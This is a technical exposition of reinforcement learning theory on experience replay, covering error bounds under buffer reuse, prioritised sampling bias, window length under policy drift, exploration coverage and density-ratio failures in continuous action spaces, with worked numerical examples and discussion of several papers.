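Here the complexity increases by more than a factor of two. With $d_\phi$ features for state-action pairs and $d_\psi$ for next states, the log covering number is of order $d_\phi^2+d_\psi$, while the regression that estimates the transition probabilities has fixed targets and a complexity of only $d_\phi$. The $d_\phi^2$ term arises because the value estimates include an exploration bonus that depends on a $d_\phi\times d_\phi$ matrix, which makes the class of possible targets much larger than the class of linear functions that the regression fits. The same can happen in deep reinforcement learning when a bonus or penalty is part of the label.

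Lin and colleagues also compare fresh data with replay. Collecting a new batch in every iteration takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ trajectories to reach an error of $\epsilon$. Adding one trajectory per iteration to a replay buffer takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$, up to an error that depends on the policy class. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as many trajectories without reuse and 4 times as many with it. Reuse makes the bounds harder to prove, but it lets every iteration learn from all the data collected so far.

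### Which buffers the argument allows

The proof requires the transitions in its sum to be chosen before the environment produces them. A buffer that keeps every transition always meets this condition, and a union bound over the rounds accounts for the buffer's growth. For DQN, ten million steps make 250 rounds, so the union bound adds $\ln 250\approx5.5$ to the logarithm.

First-in-first-out eviction also meets the condition, because which transitions are in the buffer depends only on their age, so each round uses a fixed window of time indices. A union bound over every possible window in ten million steps covers about $5\times10^{13}$ windows, which adds $\ln(5\times10^{13})\approx31.5$ to the logarithmic term. *A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (2023) applies Freedman's inequality with a union bound over two episode indices, which puts a factor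 of $K^2$ inside the logarithm. These additions are negligible next to the complexity of a neural network. However, each window has its own average distribution, and the bound does not cover states that appear only in evicted transitions.

Random deletion is also harmless if it ignores the contents of the buffer. A rule may weight or skip a transition based on anything known before its reward and next state. This changes the distribution used to average the error in the bound, but it does not change the mean of the label given the state and action. A rule that keeps only transitions with high rewards does change that mean, because it selects lucky outcomes and makes risky actions look better than they are.

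### Prioritised sampling

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) samples transitions more often when they have a large temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the label and the current prediction. The labels are noisy, so this rule selects transitions partly by their noise.

In the running example, the label is 5.5 with probability 0.8 and 4.6 with probability 0.2, and the true backup is 5.32. If the prediction is exactly right, the errors are 0.18 and 0.72, so sampling in proportion to the error draws each record with the rare label four times as often as each record with the common one. Half of all draws then have the label 4.6, the average drawn label is 5.05, and training pulls the prediction away from the correct value. The prediction settles at 5.2, where $0.8\,(5.5-f)^2=0.2\,(f-4.6)^2$, and more data does not remove this bias.

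Importance weights correct it. If the algorithm draws transition $i$ with probability $P_i$ and multiplies its loss by $1/(nP_i)$, the expected loss of a draw is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n P_i\cdot\frac{1}{nP_i}\,\ell_i=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i,$$

which is the ordinary average loss over the buffer. The argument over pairs then applies, and prioritising affects only the noise of the minibatches. A partial correction leaves part of the bias. Raising the weights to the power 0.4, for instance, moves the prediction in the example from 5.2 to 5.23. The published method strengthens the correction gradually and completes it at the end of training, so most of its updates are biased to some degree.

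In a deterministic environment, the labels have no noise for the priorities to select, so $Tg$ has zero loss on every transition. If the class is complete, any priorities then lead to the same minimiser, with or without correction.

### Sample splitting

An algorithm can avoid covering all targets by fitting each regression to transitions that had no influence on its target. It divides the data into $K$ blocks and uses a separate block in each round. With i.i.d. data, any division works.

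Splitting data at random can fail when a learning agent collects them. Suppose the algorithm randomly divides the left-or-right episodes into two halves, fits a target on one and uses the other for the next regression. If the first episode falls into the regression half, the share of left actions in the other half still depends on how that episode ended. The target therefore depends on a label it was supposed to be independent of. The blocks have to follow the order of collection, with each round using later data than all the rounds before it, so each round again needs a fresh batch.

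With $n$ transitions in total, each block has only $n/K$. To guarantee the same squared error per round as the union over pairs, splitting needs more data by a factor of

$$\frac{K\,\ln(K|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\ln(|\mathcal{F}|^2/\delta)}.$$

For a million functions and a failure probability of 1%, this factor is 51 for the 73 rounds that were enough at $\gamma=0.9$, and 960 for the 1,215 rounds that were enough at $\gamma=0.99$. Later rounds affect the final error more, so unequal blocks help. Choosing block sizes to minimise the discounted sum of errors reduces the leading factor $K$ from 1,215 to about 340.

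Splitting can still be the better choice when the horizon is short and the targets are complex. Lin and colleagues mention an earlier method for ordinary rewards that divides each batch of trajectories into $H$ groups, one for each step, and so avoids covering the value functions. This works because the trajectories in a batch are independent given the policy. Splitting multiplies the data requirement by about $H$, while covering multiplies the complexity by about $(d_\phi^2+d_\psi)/d_\phi$. With 50 features of each kind, that ratio is 51, so splitting needs less data for episodes shorter than about 50 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

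## Carrying error bounds from a changing buffer to a fixed distribution

When the function class is Bellman complete, regression on $n$ reused transitions gives a squared Bellman error of at most $c/n$ under the buffer average distribution $\bar\mu$, where $c$ depends mainly on the logarithm of the size of the class. But $\bar\mu$ depends on which policies filled the buffer, and it changes whenever new transitions replace old ones. A guarantee about the agent's behaviour requires a small error under a fixed reference distribution $\nu$, such as the distribution of state-action pairs that an optimal policy visits.

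Lazić, Yin and colleagues (2021) encounter this gap in *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration*. Their algorithm sums the Q-functions of all earlier policies and chooses actions with a softmax rule, which gives actions with higher sums exponentially higher probabilities. Instead of storing all these functions, it trains one network on a replay buffer to approximate their average. They prove that if the error in this average shrinks fast enough, the regret after $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{3/4}$ in an earlier analysis. They measure the error on the states that the optimal policy visits, but the buffer holds the states that past policies visited. They derive the condition on the error from further assumptions when the Q-functions are linear in known features, but simply assume it for neural networks.

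An error bound can carry over from $\bar\mu$ to $\nu$ through the ratio between the two distributions or through the difference between them.

### Multiplicative transfer

Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the buffer comes from the reference distribution and the rest from any other distribution $\rho$, so that $\bar\mu = \alpha\nu + (1-\alpha)\rho$. Write $g$ for the Bellman error as a function of state and action. Since $g^2$ is never negative,

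$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar\mu}[g^2] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[g^2] \ge \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar\mu}[g^2] \le \frac{c}{\alpha n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the squared error under $\nu$ is at most ten times that on the buffer, and the root-mean-square error is at most 3.2 times as large. The factor does not depend on $n$, so the error under $\nu$ still vanishes as the buffer grows if $\alpha$ stays fixed. The condition bounds the density ratio of $\nu$ to $\bar\mu$ by $1/\alpha$, which is concentrability for a single reference distribution. The algorithm does not need to identify which transitions came from $\nu$.

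The product $\alpha n$ is the number of transitions from the reference distribution, so the guarantee is as strong as if the regression had used only those. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions from $\nu$ and the agent adds 900,000 from other distributions. The bound on the error under the buffer's distribution falls tenfold, but the factor $1/\alpha$ rises from 1 to 10, so the bound on the error under $\nu$ does not change.

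Bellman completeness makes the extra data harmless, because when the class contains the backup, one function fits every region at once. Suppose instead that the class contains only constants, and the backup is 1 in the reference tenth of the buffer and 0 in the rest. The best constant is then 0.1. Its squared error is 0.09 on the buffer but 0.81 under $\nu$, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not change either number. A neural network of limited size can similarly fit common states well at the expense of rare ones.

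### Additive transfer

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If a function $h$ takes values between 0 and $M$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\bar\mu}[h] = \sum_{s,a}\big(\nu(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)\,h(s,a) \le M\sum_{\nu>\bar\mu}\big(\nu(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big) = M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\bar\mu).$$

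Setting $h = g^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2] \le \frac{c}{n} + M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\bar\mu).$$

More data shrinks only the term $c/n$. With $M = 1$ and a distance of 0.02, the root-mean-square error under $\nu$ can be as large as $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$, whatever $n$ is. This happens when 2% of the reference distribution lies on state-action pairs that the buffer lacks and the error there is as large as possible. Bellman errors can be as large as $Q_{\max}$, so setting $M = 1$ means measuring them as fractions of $Q_{\max}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $Q_{\max}$ is 100, so an error of 0.14 is an error of 14 in the predicted sum of rewards.

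Both bounds can apply to the same buffer. Suppose a group of state-action pairs makes up 2.2% of the reference distribution but only 0.22% of the buffer, and the proportions elsewhere agree closely. Then $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the distance is about 0.02. The limits on the root-mean-square error under $\nu$ are as follows.

| Squared error on the buffer | Multiplicative limit | Additive limit |
|---|---|---|
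| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.0022 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The additive bound is better than the multiplicative one when data are scarce, but worse when they are plentiful. If nine tenths of the buffer lay outside the support of $\nu$, the distance would be 0.9 and the additive bound would be useless, while the multiplicative factor would still be 3.2.

### Drift and the best window

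An agent that is still learning often needs accurate values where its current policy goes, and for the length of a round this is also a fixed distribution. Suppose that each round adds $b$ transitions and that the data distributions of consecutive rounds are at most $\delta$ apart in total variation. This $\delta$ is the drift per round. Data that are $j$ rounds old then come from a distribution at most $j\delta$ away from the current one. In a window of the latest $W$ rounds, the average distance is at most about $\delta W/2$, so the squared error under the current distribution is at most

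$$\frac{c}{Wb} + \frac{M\delta W}{2}.$$

A longer window lowers the statistical term and raises the drift term. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$W = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{M\delta b}}, \qquad\text{where the bound equals}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2cM\delta}{b}}.$$

For $c = 100$, $b = 1{,}000$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 45 rounds, or 45,000 transitions. Each term is then 0.0022, and the root-mean-square error is at most 0.067. A window of either 10 or 200 rounds raises this limit to 0.10, and a window of 1,000 rounds raises it to 0.22. Collecting four times as many transitions per round halves the bound on the squared error, and the best window then covers half as many rounds but twice as many transitions.

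The multiplicative bound limits the harm from old data. The newest round makes up $1/W$ of the window, so for any window length, the squared error under that round's distribution is at most $W \cdot c/(Wb) = c/b$, or 0.1 in the example. The additive bound exceeds this limit when the window is longer than about 2,000 rounds. If the class is complete, keeping every transition gives a guarantee no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than using only the newest round. Old transitions can do more harm when the network cannot fit every region at once.

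A drift of 0.0001 is a demanding assumption. If two policies differ by at most $\kappa$ in total variation in every state, their discounted state-action distributions can differ by up to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, because trajectories that separate early tend to stay apart. At $\gamma = 0.99$, guaranteeing a drift of at most 0.0001 requires the policy to change by at most $10^{-6}$ in total variation in every state.

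Greedy policies change much more abruptly. If two actions have estimated values of 5.32 and 5.31, a change of 0.02 in one of them can change which action is greedy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the action distribution in that state then moves by 0.9. If every episode starts in that state and the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, the drift in that round is also 0.9. Analyses that control drift therefore usually deal with policies whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters.

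### Replay windows in policy optimisation

Two analyses of algorithms that learn a policy directly show the same tradeoff between noise and staleness. *On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2021) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases expected return. To estimate this direction from old data, the algorithm weights each record by a likelihood ratio, the probability of its action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected it. This corrects the distribution of actions in each state, but the states still follow the old policies' distributions, which biases the estimate.

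Zheng and colleagues bound the bias with total variation distances, in the manner of the additive transfer. They let the learning rate in iteration $k$ be proportional to $k^{-r}$, with $r$ between 0 and 1, and keep the data of the latest $B$ policies. If $B$ is small compared with $k$, the bias is at most of the order of

$$\frac{B+t^2}{k^r},$$

where $t$ is the time the environment needs to forget its past to sufficient accuracy, and grows only as $\log k$. The learning rate limits the drift per iteration, and the buffer size limits the age of the data, so the part due to $B$ corresponds to $M\delta W/2$. The paper states at one point that the bias vanishes if the buffer grows in proportion to $k^r$, but this part of the bound would then stay constant. The buffer has to grow more slowly than $k^r$, which is the condition they give later for convergence.

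Their variance formula shows when old data help. If the gradient estimates from $W$ policies all have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the formula reduces to

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{W}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.2, averaging over 10 policies leaves 28% of the variance and averaging over 100 leaves 21%. The reduction in variance levels off while the bias keeps growing.

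The convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero at a policy that no small change can improve. When the algorithm caps the likelihood ratios, the variance adds at most a term of order $k^{-r}$, however small the buffer is, while the staleness of the data adds a term of order $B/k^r$. A growing buffer can therefore improve only the constants in this bound, not the rate. With a fixed buffer size and $r = 1/2$, the bound falls as $k^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms. The analysis also assumes that the algorithm knows the exact advantage of every replayed action under the current policy. Practical algorithms have to estimate the advantage, which is the difference between an action's value and the policy's average value in the same state.

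Stored labels add another kind of staleness. Fitted Q-iteration recomputes every label with the current target network, so old transitions are out of date only in which states and actions they cover. The algorithm in *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) instead stores an estimated advantage with every state-action pair and does not recompute it. It fits one network to the labels from the latest rounds and applies a softmax rule to the network's output to get the next policy. Each label describes the policy the agent was following when it collected the data.

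In the theorem of Peng and colleagues, the window in round $t$ contains $t^\zeta$ rounds. They assume that the policy changes by at most a constant divided by $k$ between rounds $k$ and $k+1$. The advantages then change by order $t^\zeta \cdot t^{-1} = t^{\zeta-1}$ over the window, and the statistical error is of order $t^{-\zeta/2}$. The two have the same order when $\zeta = 2/3$, which gives an error of order $t^{-1/3}$. Ignoring constants, the window covers 100 rounds after 1,000 rounds of training and 10,000 rounds after a million, so its share of the history falls from 10% to 1%.

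The same assumption gives a different window for a Bellman regression. If the drift in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t$, the earlier formula makes $W$ grow as $\sqrt t$, and the root-mean-square error falls as $t^{-1/4}$. The rate is slower because the additive transfer allows for the worst case, in which the error is concentrated where the distributions differ. It adds the drift to the squared error, so the root-mean-square error can grow with the square root of the drift. Errors in stored labels grow in proportion to the drift, which is much smaller than its square root when the drift is small.

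The theorem of Peng and colleagues also has terms that do not shrink with $t$, including the errors in the advantage estimates and in the fit. They did not check whether their policies change as slowly as the theorem assumes.

Their experiments support a window of intermediate length, but they did not try to measure the exponent 2/3. A window of about 24 rounds led to higher returns than using only the newest round on seven of eight simulated control tasks. On the humanoid walking task, the average return rose from 500 to 3,768. On twelve Atari games, they compared windows of 300,000, 500,000, 700,000 and one million records. The 500,000 window had the highest average score on five games and the 300,000 window on three, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The best length varied between games. On Asterix the score fell from 5,448 with the shortest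 window to 4,122 with the longest, while on Seaquest it rose from 5,484 to 13,843.

Peng and colleagues also varied the size of the ordinary transition buffer in Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that trains Q-functions on replayed transitions and uses them to improve a policy. Average performance peaked with a buffer of around 100,000 transitions and fell for larger buffers, up to a million. This fits the idea of a best window, but the experiment measured returns, so it cannot separate the effect of drift on the Q-functions from other effects of buffer size.

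A fixed window doesn't depend on how much the policy has changed. In *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) use a Q-function that takes the policy itself as an input, and they use a coverage measure to decide when data are too old. The measure is based on features of state-action pairs and multiplies the squared error, much as $1/\alpha$ does. When it exceeds a threshold, the current policy takes over data collection. If no feature is redundant, data from the evaluated policy itself give a value equal to the number of features, so the threshold has to be higher than that.

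In a separate analysis with independent samples, Bai and colleagues find a related trade-off in sampling from a buffer. Drawing widely from old and new data reduces the statistical error, but recent data tend to cover the current policy's features better and so speed up convergence.

### The price of an exploration floor

Exploration can guarantee that $\alpha$ is positive. If an agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, it chooses each of its $|A|$ actions with probability at least $\varepsilon/|A|$. Take any policy $\pi$ and compare how likely $\pi$ and the exploring agent are to follow the same path to a state-action pair at step $h$. The transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel, so only the $h$ choices of action matter. The agent's probability is at least $(\varepsilon/|A|)^h$ times that of $\pi$. The step-$h$ data in the buffer therefore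 contain a share of at least

$$\alpha = \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\Big)^h$$

of $\pi$'s distribution, even though the agent's greedy policy may have changed many times.

The share is tiny after a few steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, each step multiplies $1/\alpha$ by 40. After five steps, the squared error can be 100 million times as large under $\pi$ as on the buffer, and the root-mean-square error about 10,000 times as large. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the root-mean-square error can be 3.2 million times as large.

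A large $\varepsilon$ can make states late in long episodes hard to reach. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four actions, an agent whose greedy policy is already optimal takes the best action with probability 0.925 at each step. If a state can be reached only through 100 correct actions in a row, the agent gets there in about one episode in 2,400. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gets there in 47% of episodes.

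The regret bound of Liu and colleagues contains the same factor. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and a Q-function with smoothness $s$ in $d$ dimensions, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\Big)^{-K/2}\frac{H^{3/2}}{\sqrt\varrho}\;T^{\frac{s+d}{2s+d}} + \varepsilon HT,$$

without logarithms and smaller terms. Here $\varrho$ is the fraction of the buffer that each regression uses. The number $K$ lies between 1 and $H$ and describes how many exploratory steps in a row the environment requires. It is small if frequent rewards guide the agent and can be as large as $H$ if rewards are rare. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four actions and $K = 5$, the leading factor is again about 10,000.

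Liu and colleagues obtain the factor by bounding the largest Bellman error over all state-action pairs. If the error is close to its maximum on a set of pairs with probability $p$ under $\bar\mu$, the root-mean-square error on the buffer is at least about $\sqrt p$ times the maximum. A lower bound on $p$ therefore turns a bound on the buffer error into a bound on the maximum error. They use $(\varepsilon/|A|)^K$ as the lower bound, but their argument leaves out the transition probabilities. If an action leads to each of a million states with equal probability, each state follows it only once in a million times on average, whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

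The cancellation argument above avoids this problem by comparing the buffer with policies' distributions instead of with the worst single pair. This justifies the factor with $K = H$, because a regret analysis needs the error only under the distributions of the optimal policy and the agent's greedy policies. A smaller $K$ requires an additional assumption about the environment.

The term $\varepsilon HT$ is the cost of acting at random, so the best $\varepsilon$ balances lost reward against coverage. Liu and colleagues choose it in proportion to

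$$T^{-\frac{2s}{(2s+d)(K+2)}},$$

and the average regret per episode then falls at the same rate. For $s = 2$, $d = 10$ and $K = 1$, halving the average regret takes about 1,450 times as many episodes. For $K = 5$ it takes about 24 million times as many, although the regression error on the buffer itself halves with 128 times the data. These are upper bounds, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration does need exponentially many samples in the worst case.

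The increase in the error bound also depends on how the agent explores. Suppose that at the start of each episode it chooses, with probability 0.1, to act at random throughout. Any given sequence of first five actions then has probability at least $0.1 \times 4^{-5}$, or about one in 10,000, which reduces the factor for the root-mean-square error from 10,000 to about 100. This advantage disappears if the agent needs to explore after a long sequence of correct actions, since a fully random episode almost never gets that far. Deciding once per episode also limits the lost reward to $\varepsilon H$ per episode, the amount that Liu and colleagues count. If the agent decides at every step, the loss can be close to $\varepsilon H^2/2$ when $\varepsilon H$ is small, because a single random action can ruin the rest of the episode, on average half of it.

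### Where the transfers fail

If the reference distribution includes state-action pairs that never occur in the buffer, $\alpha$ is zero and the multiplicative bound is infinite. The additive bound still holds, but it includes $M$ times the probability that the reference distribution assigns to the missing pairs. For a uniform distribution over all possible screens of an Atari game, this probability is nearly 1 because the game never produces most combinations of pixels, so neither bound gives any information. A guarantee is then possible only if the function class ties the values of missing pairs to those of pairs in the buffer.

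The coverage coefficient of Peng and colleagues is infinite if the buffer lacks even one action in a state that the comparison policy visits, including an action that neither policy would choose. Their softmax rule prevents this in the states the agent visits by giving every action a positive probability, but that probability can be extremely small. In the Atari experiments, the rule divides scores by a temperature that falls towards 0.005. At that temperature, an action whose score is 0.1 lower than another's is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times less likely, so the coefficient is finite but too large for the guarantee to have practical value. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the temperature further can increase the coefficient.

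A buffer can also lose coverage. Suppose the oldest 100,000 transitions in a buffer of a million come from the reference distribution, and later policies never visit those states. At first, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the root-mean-square error under the reference distribution is at most 3.2 times the error on the buffer. DQN adds 40,000 transitions per round, so after three rounds the reference data are gone and the bound becomes infinite. The network may still output the right values, but the regression no longer has data to keep them accurate.

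Keeping every transition avoids this loss. As the buffer grows, $\alpha$ falls, but $\alpha n$ stays at 100,000, so the bound under $\nu$ stays nearly the same. It takes less memory to exempt only the reference data from eviction and give them a tenth of the weight in every regression. The remaining data then have 90% of the weight, which raises the bound on the squared error under their own distribution by a factor of at most 1.11.

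Coverage can also fail if the agent reduces $\varepsilon$ too quickly. Suppose that $\varepsilon = t^{-q}$ in episode $t$, and that reaching some state takes five particular actions, none of which the greedy policy chooses. With four actions, the expected number of visits in $T$ episodes is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \Big(\frac{t^{-q}}{4}\Big)^5 = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{t=1}^T t^{-5q}.$$

The sum grows without limit only if $q$ is at most $1/5$. For $q = 1/2$, the expected number of visits is about 0.0013 even if the agent continues forever, so even a larger buffer would almost certainly contain no data from that state. For $q = 1/10$, $\varepsilon$ is still 0.25 after a million episodes, and the agent has by then reached the state about twice on average. The $\varepsilon$ that Liu and colleagues choose falls more slowly than $T^{-1/(K+2)}$, so the expected number of visits grows with $T$.

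## What replaces density ratios when they are infinite

A buffer can still be useful for evaluating a policy when the density ratio is infinite. The buffer may hold many transitions very close to the ones the policy would produce, but none identical to them. The ratio can also be infinite only temporarily, because the agent has just reached a new part of the environment. Guarantees are still possible in both cases under other assumptions.

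### Two ways in which the ratio becomes infinite

Haußmann and colleagues identify two obstructions, one in the actions and one in the states. The first arises, for example, in an environment with a single state, where an action is any number between 0 and 1. The agent explores by adding Gaussian noise to the action it prefers. After training, the greedy policy always takes exactly one action, say 0.7. The noise produces exactly 0.7 with probability zero, so the density ratio is infinite, even if many stored actions lie between 0.69 and 0.71. The additive transfer also fails, because the total variation distance between the policy and the data is 1.

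No other data distribution solves this for all policies. A distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many actions, but there are uncountably many policies that always take one fixed action. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent often repeats its current greedy action, but the error bound also involves the optimal action and the greedy actions of later Q-functions, which usually differ at least slightly from the current one.

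The second problem arises when the data form one continuing trajectory. The martingale bound then controls the error only on the $n$ states the agent visited. If the environment draws next states from a continuous distribution, every policy has probability zero of returning exactly to any of those states. Analyses that assume mixing avoid this problem because they measure the error under the stationary distribution, which covers more than the visited states.

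### Averaging over nearby actions

A small change in the action usually changes the Bellman error only a little. Let $g$ be the Bellman error in the one-state example, $b$ the greedy action and $\omega(\sigma)$ the most that $g$ can change between two actions at distance $\sigma$ or less. Every action $a$ in the window of radius $\sigma$ around $b$ then satisfies $|g(b)| \le |g(a)| + \omega(\sigma)$, and so $|g(b)|$ is at most the average of $|g|$ over the window plus $\omega(\sigma)$. The uniform distribution over the window has a finite density ratio $C_\sigma$ to the data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives

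$$|g(b)| \le \sqrt{C_\sigma}\,\|g\|_{\bar\mu} + \omega(\sigma).$$

Suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and $g$ has slope at most 1. A window of radius $\sigma$ has length $2\sigma$, so $C_\sigma = 1/(2\sigma)$ and the bound is $0.01/\sqrt{2\sigma} + \sigma$. Its minimum is 0.070, at $\sigma \approx 0.023$. A tent-shaped error with slope 1 on both sides and the same root-mean-square error reaches 0.053 if its peak is at the greedy action, so no bound that uses only the slope and the root-mean-square error can be much better. Haußmann and colleagues prove this in any number of dimensions, up to a constant that depends on the dimension.

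The averaging takes place only in the proof. The algorithm still acts greedily and never adds noise to its final policy.

With many states, the method needs two more conditions. The data must have a density of at least $q$ relative to the product of a fixed reference distribution over states and the uniform distribution over actions. The initial state and every next state must have a density of at most $D$ relative to the same reference distribution. If the actions form a unit cube with $d_A$ dimensions, a window of radius $\sigma$ covers at least a fraction $\sigma^{d_A}$ of it, so $C_\sigma$ is at most $D/(q\,\sigma^{d_A})$.

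Let $e$ be the root-mean-square Bellman error under the data, and suppose that $\omega(\sigma) \le L\sigma^\beta$, where $\beta$ measures smoothness. Leaving out $D$ and $q$, the bound is

$$\sigma^{-d_A/2}\,e + L\sigma^\beta.$$

The two terms are equal at $\sigma = (e/L)^{2/(d_A+2\beta)}$. For function classes of moderate complexity, such as networks of fixed architecture, $e$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$ after $N$ transitions, up to logarithms. Substituting this gives an error of order

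$$L^{\frac{d_A}{d_A+2\beta}}\,N^{-\frac{\beta}{d_A+2\beta}}.$$

For a robot arm with six joints, $d_A = 6$. With $\beta = 1$, the error falls as $N^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times the data. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 takes 100 million transitions. With that much data, the regression error is 0.0001 and the best window has radius 0.1. The window fills about a millionth of the action cube, which raises the error by a factor of 1,000, to 0.1, and the change of $g$ within the window adds another 0.1. If the slope $L$ is 100 instead of 1, the bound is 32 times as large, and ordinary training does not keep a network's slope small.

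A smoother error $g$ gives a better rate, but the plain average gains nothing from smoothness beyond $\beta = 1$. If $g$ rises linearly across the window, its average equals $g(b)$ only when the window is centred on $b$, which is impossible at the edge of the action range. Extrapolating from two averages removes this linear error. Suppose $g$ averages 0.3 over a ball whose centre is 0.05 from $b$, and 0.4 over a larger ball whose centre is 0.1 away in the same direction. Twice the first average minus the second is 0.2, which equals $g(b)$ if $g$ is linear. Only the curvature of $g$ then adds an error, and the rate above holds for $\beta$ up to 2. The two averages have weights 2 and −1, so the transferred error grows by a factor of at most 3.

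| Setting | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many actions | $N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Six action dimensions, $\beta = 2$ | $N^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| Six action dimensions, $\beta = 1$ | $N^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| The same with ten state dimensions, deterministic environment and restarts | $N^{-1/18}$ | 262,144 times |

An agent can meet the condition on the data by restarting in random states and taking a random action some of the time. A single trajectory can also meet it if the regression uses only every second transition. The action in the skipped transition is sometimes random, so the next used transition still starts in a random state given the earlier used ones. If 10% of all actions are uniformly random, and a uniformly random action gives every next state at least half its reference density, then $q = 0.1^2 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. This multiplies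 the bound on the transferred error by about 14.

### The price of the action dimension is unavoidable

Haußmann and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent. Their environment has one state, and every action earns a reward of 0 or 1 with mean 1/2, apart from the actions in one small ball. There the mean is higher, by up to $L\sigma^\beta$ at the centre, where $\sigma$ is the radius of the ball. The learner does not know which of about $\sigma^{-d_A}$ disjoint balls contains this bump. Telling a mean of $1/2$ from $1/2 + \Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples, so finding the ball takes about

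$$N \approx \sigma^{-d_A}\,(L\sigma^\beta)^{-2}$$

transitions. A learner that misses the ball loses $L\sigma^\beta$ in every step, and solving for $\sigma$ gives the rate above.

With six action dimensions, $L = \beta = 1$ and a radius of 0.1, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ balls, and each needs about 100 samples, for a total of about 1.6 million. Reducing the radius to 0.05 halves the loss, but there are then a million balls that each need about 400 samples, so the total rises by a factor of 256 to about 400 million.

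The bound holds for every way of choosing actions, including strategies that adapt to earlier rewards. The function class is Bellman complete and contains one candidate for each ball, so the logarithm of its size is only about 14 for a million balls. The difficulty therefore does not come from the function class. But the class grows with $N$, and it is an open question whether the same exponent can hold for a single fixed class.

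A simulation of the regression step agrees with the theory. It measured how many uniformly random actions least squares needs to pick the right ball half the time, for one and two action dimensions, with 1,000 trials for each sample size. As the radius shrank, this number grew with the exponent of the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor. It stayed within 8.3% of a Gaussian approximation that has no fitted constants.

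### Deterministic environments

Averaging over actions is not enough if the environment is deterministic. The optimal policy may steer the agent from every state to one goal state, which has positive probability under the policy but probability zero under data from random restarts. The proof can also average over nearby states if the Bellman error changes slowly with the state as well. The rate then depends on the number $d_S$ of state dimensions and becomes $N^{-1/(d_S+d_A+2)}$ for $\beta = 1$.

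Haußmann and colleagues prove that learners with restart data cannot avoid this exponent. Their construction places the bump near a state to which every action leads. With ten state dimensions, only about one restart in ten million lands within 0.1 of that state in every coordinate. A learner that follows a trajectory reaches that state after one step, so the lower bound doesn't apply to it. But a continuing trajectory visits finitely many states, so the density-ratio argument fails even after averaging over actions. Restarts provide the randomness that the density-ratio argument requires, but they may place very little data where a good policy goes.

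Requiring value functions to change slowly with the state is also restrictive. Suppose that the state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step until it reaches 1, and that the reward equals the state. Although the rewards and dynamics are simple, the slope of $Q^*$ near 0 is unbounded for $\gamma \ge 1/2$, so no class of functions with a bounded slope contains $Q^*$.

### Well-spread feature directions

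If the Q-function is linear in known features, a few well-chosen data points determine it everywhere. Write $Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where the feature vector $\phi$ has length at most $\kappa$, and suppose that every backup is linear in the same features. The Bellman error is then also linear, $g = v\cdot\phi$ for some vector $v$. Under any distribution $\nu$ its average size is at most $\kappa\|v\|$. On the data,

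$$\|g\|_{\bar\mu}^2 = v^\top\Sigma\,v \ge \lambda\,\|v\|^2, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\bar\mu}\big[\phi\phi^\top\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the least average squared size of the features in any direction. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu|g| \le \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\|g\|_{\bar\mu}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $\nu$, so the bound applies even to state-action pairs that never occur in the data.

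For example, let the features of an action $a$ between 0 and 1 be $(1-a,\,a)$, so that every Q-function is a straight line. If half of the data use action 0.2 and half use action 0.6, then $\lambda = 0.076$, and the error at any action is at most 3.6 times the root-mean-square error on the data. The density ratio for action 1 is infinite, but a line that is nearly right at 0.2 and 0.6 can't be far off at 1 either. If the two actions are 0.4 and 0.5, $\lambda$ drops to 0.005 and the factor rises to 14, because a small error in either value tilts the line much more.

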